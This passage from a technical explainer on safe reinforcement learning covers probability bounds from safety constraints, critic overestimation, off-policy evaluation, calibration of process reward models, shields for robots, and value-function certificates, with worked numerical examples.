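| 0.995 | 50% to 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 0% to 99% |

An engineer can combine this bound with one on how often the robot finishes its task. Suppose the robot reaches the dock, safely or not, in at least 97% of episodes and breaks a rule in at most 5%. Then it reaches the dock without breaking any rule in at least 92% of episodes.

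### The discounted version

Many algorithms work with discounted totals, which give late violations less weight. Paternain and colleagues cover this case with a lemma about decreasing weights. Let u₀, u₁ and so on be the probabilities that each step is unsafe, and let w₀, w₁ and so on be positive weights that never increase. If

w₀u₀ + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … ≤ w_k × δ

then the probability of a violation at or before step k is at most δ.

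To prove this, we drop all the terms after step k. They cannot be negative, so the inequality still holds. Each remaining weight is at least w_k, so w_k × (u₀ + … + u_k) is also at most w_k × δ. Dividing by w_k shows that the unsafe probabilities up to step k add up to at most δ. By the union bound, the probability that any step up to k is unsafe is then also at most δ.

Equal weights give the result for the plain average. For discounting, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, and the *discounted share* of safe steps is their weighted average, with 1 for a safe step and 0 for an unsafe one. The lemma then guarantees a violation probability of at most δ up to step T if

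discounted share ≥ 1 − (1 − γ) × γ^T × δ

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, the discounted share must be about 0.99982 for safety up to step 100 and 0.999997 for safety up to step 500.

The thresholds are close to 1 because discounting gives late steps little weight. Step 100 carries only 0.37% of the total, so a policy that is unsafe only at step 100, and only in 5% of episodes, loses 0.018% of its discounted share. The threshold cannot be lower, because it would then admit a policy that is unsafe at step 100 in slightly more than 5% of episodes.

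The guarantee also covers only the first T steps. A robot that is safe for 1,300 steps and unsafe at every later step has a discounted share of 0.999998, which passes the test for 500 steps. Like the plain version, the theorem assumes that a much safer policy exists, here one whose probability of staying safe forever equals the threshold.

*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) adapts the method to systems that cannot return to a starting state after every training run. Its threshold, 1 − δ × (1 − γ^T × (1 − γ)), is only about 0.950 for 100 steps and does not give the guarantee, so the 2019 formula should be used instead. For example, a robot that crosses a forbidden zone for one step, at step 10 of every episode, has a discounted share of 0.991, which is above the threshold, but no wholly safe episodes.

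### When violations cluster

The expected number of violations can be written as

E[N] = P(at least one violation) × (average number of unsafe steps in a bad episode)

The union bound overestimates the probability of an unsafe episode by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in episodes that have at least one. It is exact if no episode has more than one unsafe step, and 20 times too high if unsafe episodes have 20 unsafe steps on average.

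Suppose the warehouse robot speeds in 1% of its episodes, for 20 steps each time. Then E[N] is 0.2, so the bound on the probability of a violation is 20%. To meet the constraint for a 5% allowance, the robot would have to speed in at most 0.25% of episodes. The bound also depends on how often the robot acts. One second of speeding counts as 50 violations if it acts 50 times a second and 100 if it acts 100 times a second, although the behaviour is the same.

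Ending the episode at the first violation makes the bound exact, as long as the violation is counted only once. If the simulation instead leaves the robot in the unsafe state until the time limit, a collision at step 20 of 100 counts as about 80 violations.

If the robot should continue after a violation, the designer can add a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether a violation has occurred, and assign a cost of 1 only when it changes to yes. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a violation. However, this makes the training signal sparser, because a policy that violates a rule for 5 steps receives the same cost as one that violates it for 50.

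### Learning how much safety should pay

Paternain and colleagues train a policy under their constraint by adding λ to the reward for every safe step. The algorithm raises λ while the policy is less safe than required and lowers it when the policy is safer. This weight, a *Lagrange multiplier*, replaces the penalty or bonus that a designer would otherwise have to guess.

They prove that if rewards are bounded, policies can take any form and some policy meets the constraint with room to spare, there is a weight λ at which the best weighted return, minus λ times the threshold, equals the best return under the constraint. For neural networks, the difference between these two values grows with the network's approximation error. An unsafe policy may still have the same weighted return as the safe one at that λ, as happened in the previous section with a penalty of exactly 10.

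In a test of the method, a simulated robot had to cross a square area with five obstacles. The discount factor was 0.95, and the required safety was 0.999 for each obstacle. By the union bound, meeting all five requirements would mean avoiding every obstacle with probability at least 0.995. Average safety reached the required level after about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, and the final policy was safer than required.

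The researchers ran the policy 500 times at each check, too few to confirm such a high requirement. Even if none of the 500 runs had a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability would be 0.6%, six times the allowance for one obstacle.

The experiment is better evidence about the choice of weights. The learned λ was 1.128 for the easiest obstacle and 2.835 for the hardest, a rectangle near the goal. Using 1.128 for all the obstacles left the robot less safe than required. Using 2.835 for all of them made it safe, but it earned less reward than with separate weights.

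### Constraining the probability itself

The union bound makes the constraint stricter than the user's requirement, so it may exclude good policies. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) calculate how much this can reduce return and train policies directly on the probability of a wholly safe episode.

Every policy whose average share of safe steps is at least 1 − δ/n meets the user's requirement, and every policy that meets the requirement has an average share of at least 1 − δ. The best return under the requirement therefore lies between the best returns under these two thresholds. For n = 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.9995 and 0.95.

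The multiplier λ also limits how much return the best policy gains when the threshold is relaxed. The return lost by using the stricter constraint is therefore at most

λ × δ × (1 − 1/n)

where λ is its value at the stricter threshold. If λ is 200 points, the loss in the example is at most 9.9 points. The proof assumes that the policy's form is flexible enough to represent any behaviour.

Training on the probability requires its *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises it fastest. Let G be 1 if the episode is wholly safe and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues show that, from a safe starting state,

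gradient of P(wholly safe) = E[G × (sum over steps of ∇ log π(a|s))]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. In effect, the algorithm makes every action in a wholly safe episode slightly more likely. The formula is also the usual gradient for a robot that receives one point at the end of each wholly safe episode.

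The first version of the method learns nothing about safety from an episode with a violation, because G is 0. A second version therefore replaces G at each step with an estimate of the probability that the robot will stay safe from then on, as long as it has been safe so far. The algorithm can then learn from the safe part of an episode that later goes wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that this reduces the variance of the multiplying factor, but they note that the proof does not account for the other factor, ∇ log π.

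One of their tests was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly. They added a speed limit for the whole flight and required 95% of flights to obey it throughout. Each method had ten training runs, and they evaluated every policy on 200 flights:

| Training method | Wholly safe flights |
|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 84.3% |
| Constraint on the average share | 89.0% |
| Constraint on the probability, basic gradient | 93.3% |
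| Constraint on the probability, estimated future safety | 95.3% |

The last method also had a return close to that of the unconstrained policies, while the two methods in the middle rows had lower returns that were similar to each other.

The 89.0% does not contradict the theorem. A policy that met the constraint of 1 − δ/n would be wholly safe in at least 95% of flights, so at least some of the policies in that row did not meet it. For 1,000 steps, the required share of safe steps is 0.99995, and a lander that goes too fast probably does so for many steps in a row. The comparison therefore tests which constraint is easier to train on.

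On a navigation task with obstacles, Chen and colleagues trained policies with a range of fixed weights and evaluated each on 500 episodes. At the same level of safety, the policies trained on the probability generally had higher returns. They also compared the methods on two Safety Gym tasks:

| Task and method | Return | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, no constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% |
| PointGoal1, average share | 5.63 | 89.39% |
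| PointGoal1, probability | 6.76 | 94.30% |
| CarGoal1, no constraint | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| CarGoal1, average share | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| CarGoal1, probability | 14.62 | 99.06% |

The difference in return between the two constrained methods on PointGoal1 is small compared with their standard deviations of about 6. The safety figures are probably average shares of safe steps. Each method had ten policies, each evaluated five times. If each evaluation was one episode, the percentage of wholly safe episodes would be a multiple of 2, which 94.30% is not. If the average share of safe steps is 94.30%, the probability of a wholly safe episode is at most 94.30% and could be far lower.

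### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied a constraint of this kind to real robots at Caltech. They tried constraining the probability directly, but this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They went back to assigning a cost to every unsafe step and worked out how discounting affects the guarantee.

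In their conversion, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/n and a safe step costs −δ/n, and the expected discounted total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this is the constraint of Paternain and colleagues. With discounting, it guarantees only that

P(at least one violation) ≤ δ × κ

where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over the steps t = 0 to n − 1. The discounted sum counts a violation at step t as only γ^t, and κ corrects for this. The guarantee therefore weakens by δ × (κ − 1), an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1 for a fixed episode length. For longer episodes it grows very quickly:

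| Steps in an episode | κ at γ = 0.99 | κ at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.71 | 1.05 |
| 500 | 30 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | about 2,300 | 1.72 |

For 100 steps at γ = 0.99, an intended 5% allowance becomes 8.6%. Mestres and colleagues point out that dividing δ/n by κ in the cost restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint stricter.

The robots' episodes lasted ten seconds, with γ = 0.99. The humanoid, a Unitree G1, took 50 steps a second and had an allowance of 10%. Over its 500 steps, the conversion bounds the probability of a violation by 0.1 × 30 = 3, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The drone, a small Crazyflie, took 1,000 steps per episode and had an allowance of 5%, so its bound is about 115. To restore the humanoid's guarantee, the permitted discounted share of unsafe steps would have to fall from 0.02% to 0.0007%.

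In the experiments, the cost also varied among safe states, so the robot did better by staying well away from the limit. The training algorithm, RSGF-RL, makes the parameter change that PPO proposes if its estimated effect on the constraint is acceptable, and otherwise looks for the closest acceptable change. This is meant to keep the policy safe during training as well as at the end. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the policy exceeds the limit by no more than the bias of the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks with more episodes. A policy that starts out unsafe approaches this level gradually.

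The researchers trained the humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 m high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure within its footprint. While squatting, its base had to stay above 0.4 m, and while crawling, its base and head had to stay below 0.2 m. Training took 520 to 790 million simulated steps per task and was repeated with five random seeds.

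RSGF-RL produced far fewer episodes with violations than PPO on the walking task, with a comparable final reward. It also kept to the height limits for squatting and crawling, which PPO did not. On squatting, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which learns the weight of its safety penalty, and performed about equally well. PPO with a fixed safety penalty matched RSGF-RL, but only with a well-chosen penalty size. The paper shows the violation rates as curves, without final percentages.

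The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds, while staying at least 0.1 m away from the edge of the arena and from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. An episode ended only on contact or at the time limit, so a quarter of a second inside the safety margin counted as 25 violations. In simulation, RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training, with a return comparable to PPO's. PPO already had penalties for unsafe flight, and increasing them made its training unstable.

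The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena, and they show the humanoid performing its tasks. They do not report the number of trials or failures, so these demonstrations do not bound the probability of a violation.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theory. They used fewer episodes per update than the proof requires and did not satisfy its condition on update size. They also have no tight bounds on the bias of their estimates. The height limit for crawling tightened from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, which the analysis does not directly cover. They describe their probability guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed.

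At each update, the algorithm also estimates the constraint from segments of only 24 or 32 steps and counts no cost after a segment ends. For the humanoid, a segment covers about half a second of a ten-second episode. The conversion applies to the total cost over a whole episode, which is therefore not the quantity that the algorithm keeps below the limit.

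## Using an estimated value in place of the true one

The conversions need the true value V, but an engineer usually has only an estimate of it, such as a critic's output. Write V̂ for the estimate, and suppose that it exceeds V by at most ε. Then V is at least V̂ − ε, and the conversion for mixed rewards becomes

p ≥ (V̂ − ε − S) / (R − S)

If the estimate V̂ may be too high by up to ε, the bound falls by ε/(R − S). For the warehouse robot with V̂ = 80, R = 100 and S = 50, the bound is 60% if the estimate is exact, but it falls to 0% and is vacuous if the estimate may be 30 points too high. For a 0/1 critic, R is 1 and S is 0, so the bound falls by ε.

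Only overestimates can invalidate the lower bound. If the true value is 80 and the critic outputs 70, the bound is 40% instead of 60%, which is looser but still correct. If the true value is 60 and the critic outputs 80, the calculated bound is 60%, although the true value guarantees only 20%. The success probability may still be above 60%, because discounting makes the bound loose, but the calculation no longer proves it.

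### Why critics overestimate

Many critics learn by *Q-learning*, which estimates a value for every action in a state and takes the largest estimate as the value of the state. Suppose the robot chooses among five actions that are all worth 60, and each estimate is wrong by a random amount between −10 and 10. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest averages 66.7. In general, if the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the largest of m estimates is too high by ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average.

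The errors need not be random for the largest estimate to be too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With five actions and a root-mean-square error of 10 points, C is 100 and the largest estimate is at least 5 points too high. It is exactly 5 points too high if four estimates are 5 points too high and the fifth is 20 points too low.

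Critics also *bootstrap*, meaning they learn the value of a state from their own estimate for the next one. An overestimate for one state therefore spreads backwards to every state that leads to it. If each update adds 0.05 points too much at γ = 0.99, the excess approaches 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 points over a long episode. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) points out that overestimates spread more readily than underestimates, because the algorithm favors actions with the highest estimates.

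Sparse data makes the errors larger. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the exact values of ten actions at a limited number of states. The curves were inaccurate between these states, and the largest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve matched every data point but had larger errors between them.

They then tested DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, on Atari games. They compared its average value estimates with the discounted returns that the trained policies earned. In the six games they plotted, the estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores fell when the overestimation began.

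Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best action and another to estimate its value, so an error in the first is less likely to recur in the second. The estimates came much closer to the true values. Still, *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its accuracy depends on the quality of the second network's estimates.

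An engineer can evaluate a finished policy without taking a maximum by training a new critic on the actions the policy takes. But if the engineer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that choice also takes a maximum. With 20 equally good policies and estimation errors spread evenly between −5 and 5 points, the highest estimate is 4.5 points too high on average.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

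A critic's training loss usually measures the *Bellman error*, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the critic's outputs are substituted into it. If this error is zero in every state, a discounted critic is exactly right, so a small Bellman error might seem to imply a small error in the value.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how weak the connection is between a critic's Bellman error and the error in its values. If a critic is 100 points too high everywhere and γ = 0.99, its Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1, because the excess appears on both sides of the Bellman equation and nearly cancels. A critic that is randomly 1 point too high or too low has the same average absolute Bellman error, even though its values are off by only a hundredth as much.

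The value error in a state equals the discounted average of the Bellman error over the states the policy visits from that state onward, divided by 1 − γ. For V̂ to be at most 5 points too high at γ = 0.99, this average must be at most 0.05 points. A training loss doesn't measure this average, because it averages over the states in the training data instead.

If data are missing, a critic can satisfy the equation on all the available data and still be badly wrong. Suppose the data contain the robot's move from the aisle to the crossing but nothing that happens afterwards. A critic that gives the aisle a value of 80 and the crossing a value of 80/0.99 ≈ 80.8 satisfies the equation exactly on these data, even if the robot always crashes at the crossing and both values should be 0. Discounting ruled out false solutions in the storeroom only because the equation held in every state.

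Fujimoto and colleagues also found the problem in ordinary benchmark tasks. They trained critics in three ways on a million steps collected by the policy under evaluation. Critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had the lowest Bellman error, but their value errors were larger than those of critics trained with an iterative method. When the data came from a different policy, direct minimisation produced critics with almost no Bellman error but large value errors on that same data.

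### Fresh test episodes

The simplest way to get a valid lower bound is to run the finished policy on new episodes that were not used to train or choose it. A statistical inequality then gives a lower bound on V at some confidence level, and the conversion turns this into a lower bound on p at the same level. But someone who can run the episodes can usually also see whether they succeed, and counting the successes gives a better bound.

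Suppose that 300 episodes out of 300 succeed. By direct counting, the lower bound on p at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/300), or 0.990. Now suppose that a success returns 100 points and a failure returns 0, and an engineer applies Hoeffding's inequality to the same 300 returns. The lower bound on V is the average return minus

100 × √(ln 20 / (2 × 300)) = 7.07

This gives V ≥ 92.9 and p ≥ 0.929. The inspector who counts successes can rule out failure probabilities above 1%, while the engineer who uses the returns can rule out only those above 7.1%. Reaching 0.99 with Hoeffding's inequality would take 14,979 successes in a row, compared with 299 by direct counting.

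Incidental reward and discounting weaken the result further:

| Use of the 300 successful episodes | Lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| Count the successes | 0.990 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, failures return 0 | 0.929 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, failures may return up to 50 | 0.859 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, failures return 0, γ = 0.99 and every success takes 20 steps | 0.747 |

The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for all 300 returns being identical. A sharper form gives 0.990 in the second row, where every return equals the maximum, but it can't undo the reduction from discounting in the last row.

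### Reusing old data

When engineers cannot run the new policy, they can use *off-policy evaluation* to estimate its value from records of an older policy in the same warehouse. One method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For each step of an episode, the engineer divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old policy's probability. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight. The average of the weighted returns has an expected value equal to the new policy's true value, provided that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take and that both sets of probabilities are known.

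Even small differences between the policies multiply over an episode. If the ratio can be as high as 1.2 at each of 20 steps, a single weight can reach 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The weighted return then has a range of about 3,800 points, and with 300 episodes Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 271 points instead of 7. Reducing the subtraction to 7 points again would take about 441,000 old episodes. Applying the weights to successes instead of returns avoids the conversion but leaves the same problem, because a weighted success can count as 38. Inequalities that use the variance subtract less if large weights are rare. For long episodes, reweighting works well only if the two policies behave almost identically.

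### Pessimistic critics

Another approach is to make the critic's estimates deliberately low. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum of several estimates. This extends an idea from the algorithm TD3, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The paper notes that averaging several overestimates never removes the bias completely, because the average is still too high.

The minimum is not guaranteed to be a lower bound either. If ten critics each had an independent 50% chance of being too high, all ten, and therefore their minimum, would be too high about 0.1% of the time. But critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, especially where the data have gaps. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* also shows that, with approximation errors, several sets of values can nearly satisfy TD3's update rule, so training may settle on the wrong one.

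Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, measured how much pessimism helps. They trained an ensemble of critics to predict whether a language model would solve a problem. They then combined the predictions, giving more weight to critics that had been accurate on similar examples and to critics with lower outputs. On four sets of problems with images, this reduced the average squared overestimate by 24%, from 0.195 to 0.148. Substantial overestimates remained, so the combined prediction was a better estimate of the probability of success but not a lower bound on it.

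### An average over starts and a guarantee for each start

Test episodes bound the success probability only for episodes that start the same way. If all 300 began on the same square, the bound of 0.990 applies to that square. If the inspector chose a random starting square for each episode, it applies to the average of p over all squares.

With an average success probability of 0.99, the robot can still fail every time from 1% of the squares, as long as it always succeeds from the rest. If it starts each morning from a charging station on one of those squares, it will fail every morning. By Markov's inequality, the squares with a failure probability of 10% or more can make up as much as 10% of the total.

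A guarantee for each square needs far more testing. For 1,000 squares, an inspector who wants to be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99 on all of them at once needs 986 straight successes from each, or nearly a million episodes in total. If the state also includes positions, speeds and moving workers, the number of possible states is unlimited, so testing cannot cover them one at a time.

A critic is useful despite its errors because it can produce an estimate for a state where nobody has started a trial. It is also fast enough to monitor a moving robot, when there is no time to run 300 trials from its current position. An engineer can train it on old data when new trials are expensive or dangerous. In each case, the conversion can give a guarantee only if a separate argument, such as an inequality checked at every state, bounds the estimate's error.

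*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses a critic to monitor a robot arm that has learned its tasks from human demonstrations. Each moment gets a safety score based on whether the target object is in view, whether it looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. The critic predicts the lowest score over the rest of the run. When this prediction approaches zero, the system changes the robot's next action in the direction that raises the prediction.

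Ahmed and Begum trained the critic on about 500 runs per task in a simulated copy of the scene, and about 40% of those runs failed. On a real arm, policies that failed when they disturbed the scene succeeded consistently with the monitor. They state that an exact version of their value function would give a formal guarantee, but a learned one offers only "empirical assurance". That assurance applies only while conditions stay close to the training data, with objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their expected positions. Only the sign of the critic's output has a fixed meaning, so the output can't be read as a probability.

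### Learning the success probability directly

Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, train a critic to output the success probability p itself. They record many episodes of a finished policy in a simulator. Each pair of consecutive states gives the critic, a neural network, one training example. The target output is 1 if the first state is in the goal set, 0 if it is in the unsafe set, and otherwise the network's own estimate for the next state. A slowly changing copy of the network supplies these estimates, which makes training more stable.

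This is the undiscounted 0/1 value, so the method loses nothing to discounting and needs no conversion. It assumes that every episode eventually reaches either the goal or the unsafe set, since the equations could otherwise have false solutions. It requires no knowledge of how the simulator works or how the random disturbances are distributed. Simulated episodes have a time limit, but an episode that reaches it does not count as a failure, because the method uses the network's estimate for the last state in place of the rest of the episode.

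To test the network, the researchers chose 1,000 states for each system and ran the policy 4,000 times from each. They then calculated a *Wilson interval*, an approximate confidence interval for a success rate, at 99.5% confidence. A state counted as truly successful if the whole interval was at or above 0.99, and as truly unsuccessful if it was all below 0.99. With 4,000 runs, a successful state has roughly 22 failures or fewer, and an unsuccessful one has 58 or more. Less than 4.5% of the states fell in between and were unclear. At 99.5% confidence per state, about five errors are expected in 1,000 states, so the test is reliable enough to detect error rates of several percent.

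They compared their critic with Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning (LCRL), which looks for states from which the policy succeeds under every possible disturbance up to a given size. This worst-case standard can be far too strict when disturbances are random. In a simple example with one moving point, applying the strongest possible disturbance at every step always keeps the point from reaching its target. LCRL therefore marks every state outside the target as unsuccessful, even though the point is very likely to reach the target from many of them.

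The first full test was a simulated race in which one drone has to overtake another and fly through a gate, while the opponent's acceleration varies at random. The test used three random seeds. At the standard thresholds, the paper's critic had far fewer missed alarms (unsuccessful states classed as successful) than LCRL, and somewhat fewer false alarms. A stricter threshold reduced LCRL's missed alarms to a similar level, but then more than 6% of its results were false alarms.

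The second test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to pass the 50-metre mark without falling while random disturbances changed its speed. The median rate of missed alarms was about 4% higher for LCRL than for the new critic, which had almost no false alarms. The two methods' lowest missed-alarm rates across runs were very close.

A correct worst-case method should have no missed alarms in these tests, because a state that is safe under every disturbance is also safe under random ones. LCRL's missed alarms must therefore come from errors in learning. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that LCRL had not found the worst disturbances on Hopper. The results show that their critic was more accurate than a learned approximation of the worst case, but not that it was more accurate than worst-case analysis itself. Their critic also took longer to train on Hopper, about 8.5 hours compared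 with 6 minutes for LCRL.

### A critic trained only on failures

Fontanari and colleagues also trained the Hopper critic without a goal. The target output was 0 after a fall and the network's own estimate for the next state otherwise. The network classed every state as unsafe, which was correct for 74.6% of the test states, but 23.6% were safe. They attribute this to 0 being the only fixed target in training, so that every update could only move the estimates towards it.

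An output of 0 everywhere satisfies these equations. Over an infinite time it may even be correct, because a robot that always has some risk of falling will eventually fall. But it was wrong for the test, which was about whether Hopper would fall within 500 steps. Adding a goal lets an episode end in success, where the target output is 1.

### A shield that fell short of its target

The researchers then used their critic as a *shield*, a monitor that hands control to a safer policy when the estimated chance of success is too low. In Hopper, the main policy was fast and had been trained without disturbances. The backup policy was slower, and the critic estimated the backup's probability of success. At each step, the shield simulated the next move several times and averaged the critic's estimates for the resulting states. If the average was below 0.99, the backup policy took over.

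Hopper had to move forward 6 metres without falling. The researchers ran 100 trials with the shield and 100 without it, using the same disturbances for both, and repeated this with 11 random seeds:

| Largest disturbance (m/s) | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 0.15 | 97.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.20 | 91.0% | 83.1% |

The critic had trained on disturbances of up to 0.15. At that level, the shield prevented about 70% of the failures, but the success rate was 97.2% instead of the intended 99%. The success rate also varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which implies that at least one seed had 93 or fewer successes in 100 trials.

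Fontanari and colleagues believe the critic was less accurate because the fast policy took Hopper into states that were rare in the training data. This explanation is plausible, since the training data came from the backup policy, but they did not test it.

Even an exact critic would not ensure a 99% success rate with this shield. Suppose each step of the fast policy has a 1% chance of causing a fall and otherwise leads to a state from which the backup policy always succeeds. The average success probability after the next step is 0.99, so the shield never intervenes. The probability that the robot is still upright after 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A limit on the risk of the whole run would have to account for the risk taken at earlier steps.

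### Critics for language models

Researchers have also measured the errors of 0/1 critics on language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. The state is the question plus the steps written so far, and the language model is the policy. The only reward is an undiscounted 1 for a correct final answer, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model finishes it correctly. A critic that estimates this probability is a *process reward model*.

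In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a leading openly available process reward model with six small language models. They estimated the true success probability by having the language model complete each partial solution several times. To calculate the *expected calibration error*, they grouped the reward model's predictions by size, found the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps.

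The table gives the results for two of the language models, before and after a correction to the critic. MATH500 contains competition problems similar to those used for the correction, while AIME is a harder competition that the correction did not cover.

| Language model and problems | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 27.9 points | 9.4 points |
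| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 11.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 23.6 points | 0.4 points |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 50.8 points | 6.9 points |

Most of the errors were overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates accounted for 97% of the uncorrected critic's squared error. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also found that two process reward models were overconfident on MATH500, and that the weaker one was more overconfident.

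The corrected error of 0.4 points is weak evidence that the critic is accurate. Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of AIME problems on a single attempt, so a critic that always predicts a number near zero would do equally well. Park and colleagues warn that a critic can score well on this measure by giving every question the same average.

When a program uses the critic to decide how many solutions to generate, overestimates can make it generate too few. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the program needs 21 independent attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. If the critic's estimate is 0.9, the program stops after two, and the real chance is 36%. In the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the program made about one attempt per question with the uncorrected critic and answered 22.8% correctly. With the corrected critic, it made about 41 attempts per question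 and answered 46.2% correctly, close to the 47.6% it achieved with a fixed 64 attempts.

One cause of the overestimates is that the success probability depends on the policy. Qiao and colleagues split a critic's error into its error for the language model that generated its training data and the difference in success probability between that model and the one now in use. If a strong model can finish a partial solution 80% of the time and a weak one 50%, a critic that is exactly right for the strong model will overestimate the weak one's chance by 30 percentage points. The same can happen to a robot's critic if the policy changes after the critic's training ends.

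To correct the critic, Park and colleagues replaced its final layer and trained it to predict several quantiles of the success probability instead of a single number. The 10% quantile should lie below the true probability in about 90% of cases, which gives the program a cautious estimate. This guarantee applies over many questions and not to each one, much like a robot's average over starting squares.

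Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, developed a correction that can supply any quantile without retraining. They used the same critic and language models but reported larger errors on AIME. For R1-Qwen-7B, the error was 77 points before their correction and 42 after it. When they implemented the method by Park and colleagues themselves, the error was 43 points, compared with 6.9 in the original paper, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on how the correction is carried out. Ma and colleagues also say that their correction cannot fix a critic that ranks solutions badly and is sensitive to differences between the training problems and new ones.

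A further difficulty in training a language model on a critic's output is that the policy changes with every update. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that errors in a reward's calibration carry over to the trained policy. It compares earlier methods that use estimated probabilities as rewards and finds that none measures calibration on the policy's own outputs during training.

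## Certificates that check a value function at every state

If a critic's output satisfies an inequality in every state, it gives a valid bound on the success probability, even if it is inaccurate. A function that satisfies the inequality is called a *certificate*.

### A one-sided Bellman inequality

The exact discounted 0/1 value satisfies an equation in every state. A certificate v needs only one side of each equation. For a discount factor γ below 1, suppose that v never exceeds some fixed number c and that

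v(s) ≤ 1 in the goal set

v(s) ≤ 0 in the unsafe set

v(s) ≤ γ × (average of v over the possible next states) everywhere else

Then v(s) ≤ p from every starting state.

To prove this, we apply the inequality to the next state, then to the one after that, and so on for k steps. An episode that has docked by then, after τ steps, contributes at most γ^τ. One that has ended in a collision contributes at most 0, and one that is still running contributes at most γ^k × c. Hence, for positive c,

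v(s) ≤ E[γ^τ; success within k steps] + γ^k × c

As k grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the first approaches the discounted value V. So v is at most V, which is at most p.

Suppose a critic for the three squares on the way to the dock gives these outputs at γ = 0.99:

| Square | Critic's output v | γ × average of v over next squares |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.88 | 0.891 |
| Crossing | 0.68 | 0.686 |
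| Aisle | 0.66 | 0.673 |

With v = 1 at the dock and v = 0 after a collision, every inequality holds, so a robot starting in the aisle docks with probability at least 0.66. The exact discounted value in the aisle is 0.694, and the success probability is 0.72. The critic's values are wrong on every square, but the errors only make the bound looser, and it remains valid.

A critic that overestimates the probability of success violates the inequality in at least one state. For example, if it outputs 0.75 in the aisle, the inequality for the aisle requires a value of at least 0.758 at the crossing, but the inequality for the crossing allows at most 0.715. The check must include every state to catch such overestimates. In the previous section, the critic with no data beyond the crossing satisfied the equation on all its data, even though the robot always crashed.

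### What a small violation costs

A trained critic will usually violate the inequality slightly in some states. Suppose the violation is never larger than η:

v(s) ≤ γ × (average of v over the possible next states) + η

Subtracting a constant c from v everywhere lowers the left side by c but the right side by only γ × c. Choosing c = η/(1 − γ) makes up exactly the missing η, so the reduced function is a valid certificate and

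p ≥ v(s) − η/(1 − γ)

A violation of 0.001 in every state weakens the bound by up to 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and by up to 1 at γ = 0.999, where the bound becomes vacuous.

This is the error for an episode that never ends. Repeating the iteration with η included shows that the error is also at most η times the expected number of steps in an episode. From the aisle, an episode lasts 3.47 steps on average, so a violation of 0.001 causes an error of at most 0.0035. An engineer who can prove a limit on the episode's expected length can therefore tolerate much larger violations.

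### Certificates without discounting

For safety alone, it is easier to bound the failure probability from above. Suppose a function F satisfies

F(s) ≥ 0 everywhere

F(s) ≥ 1 in the unsafe set

F(s) ≥ average of F over the possible next states, in every safe state

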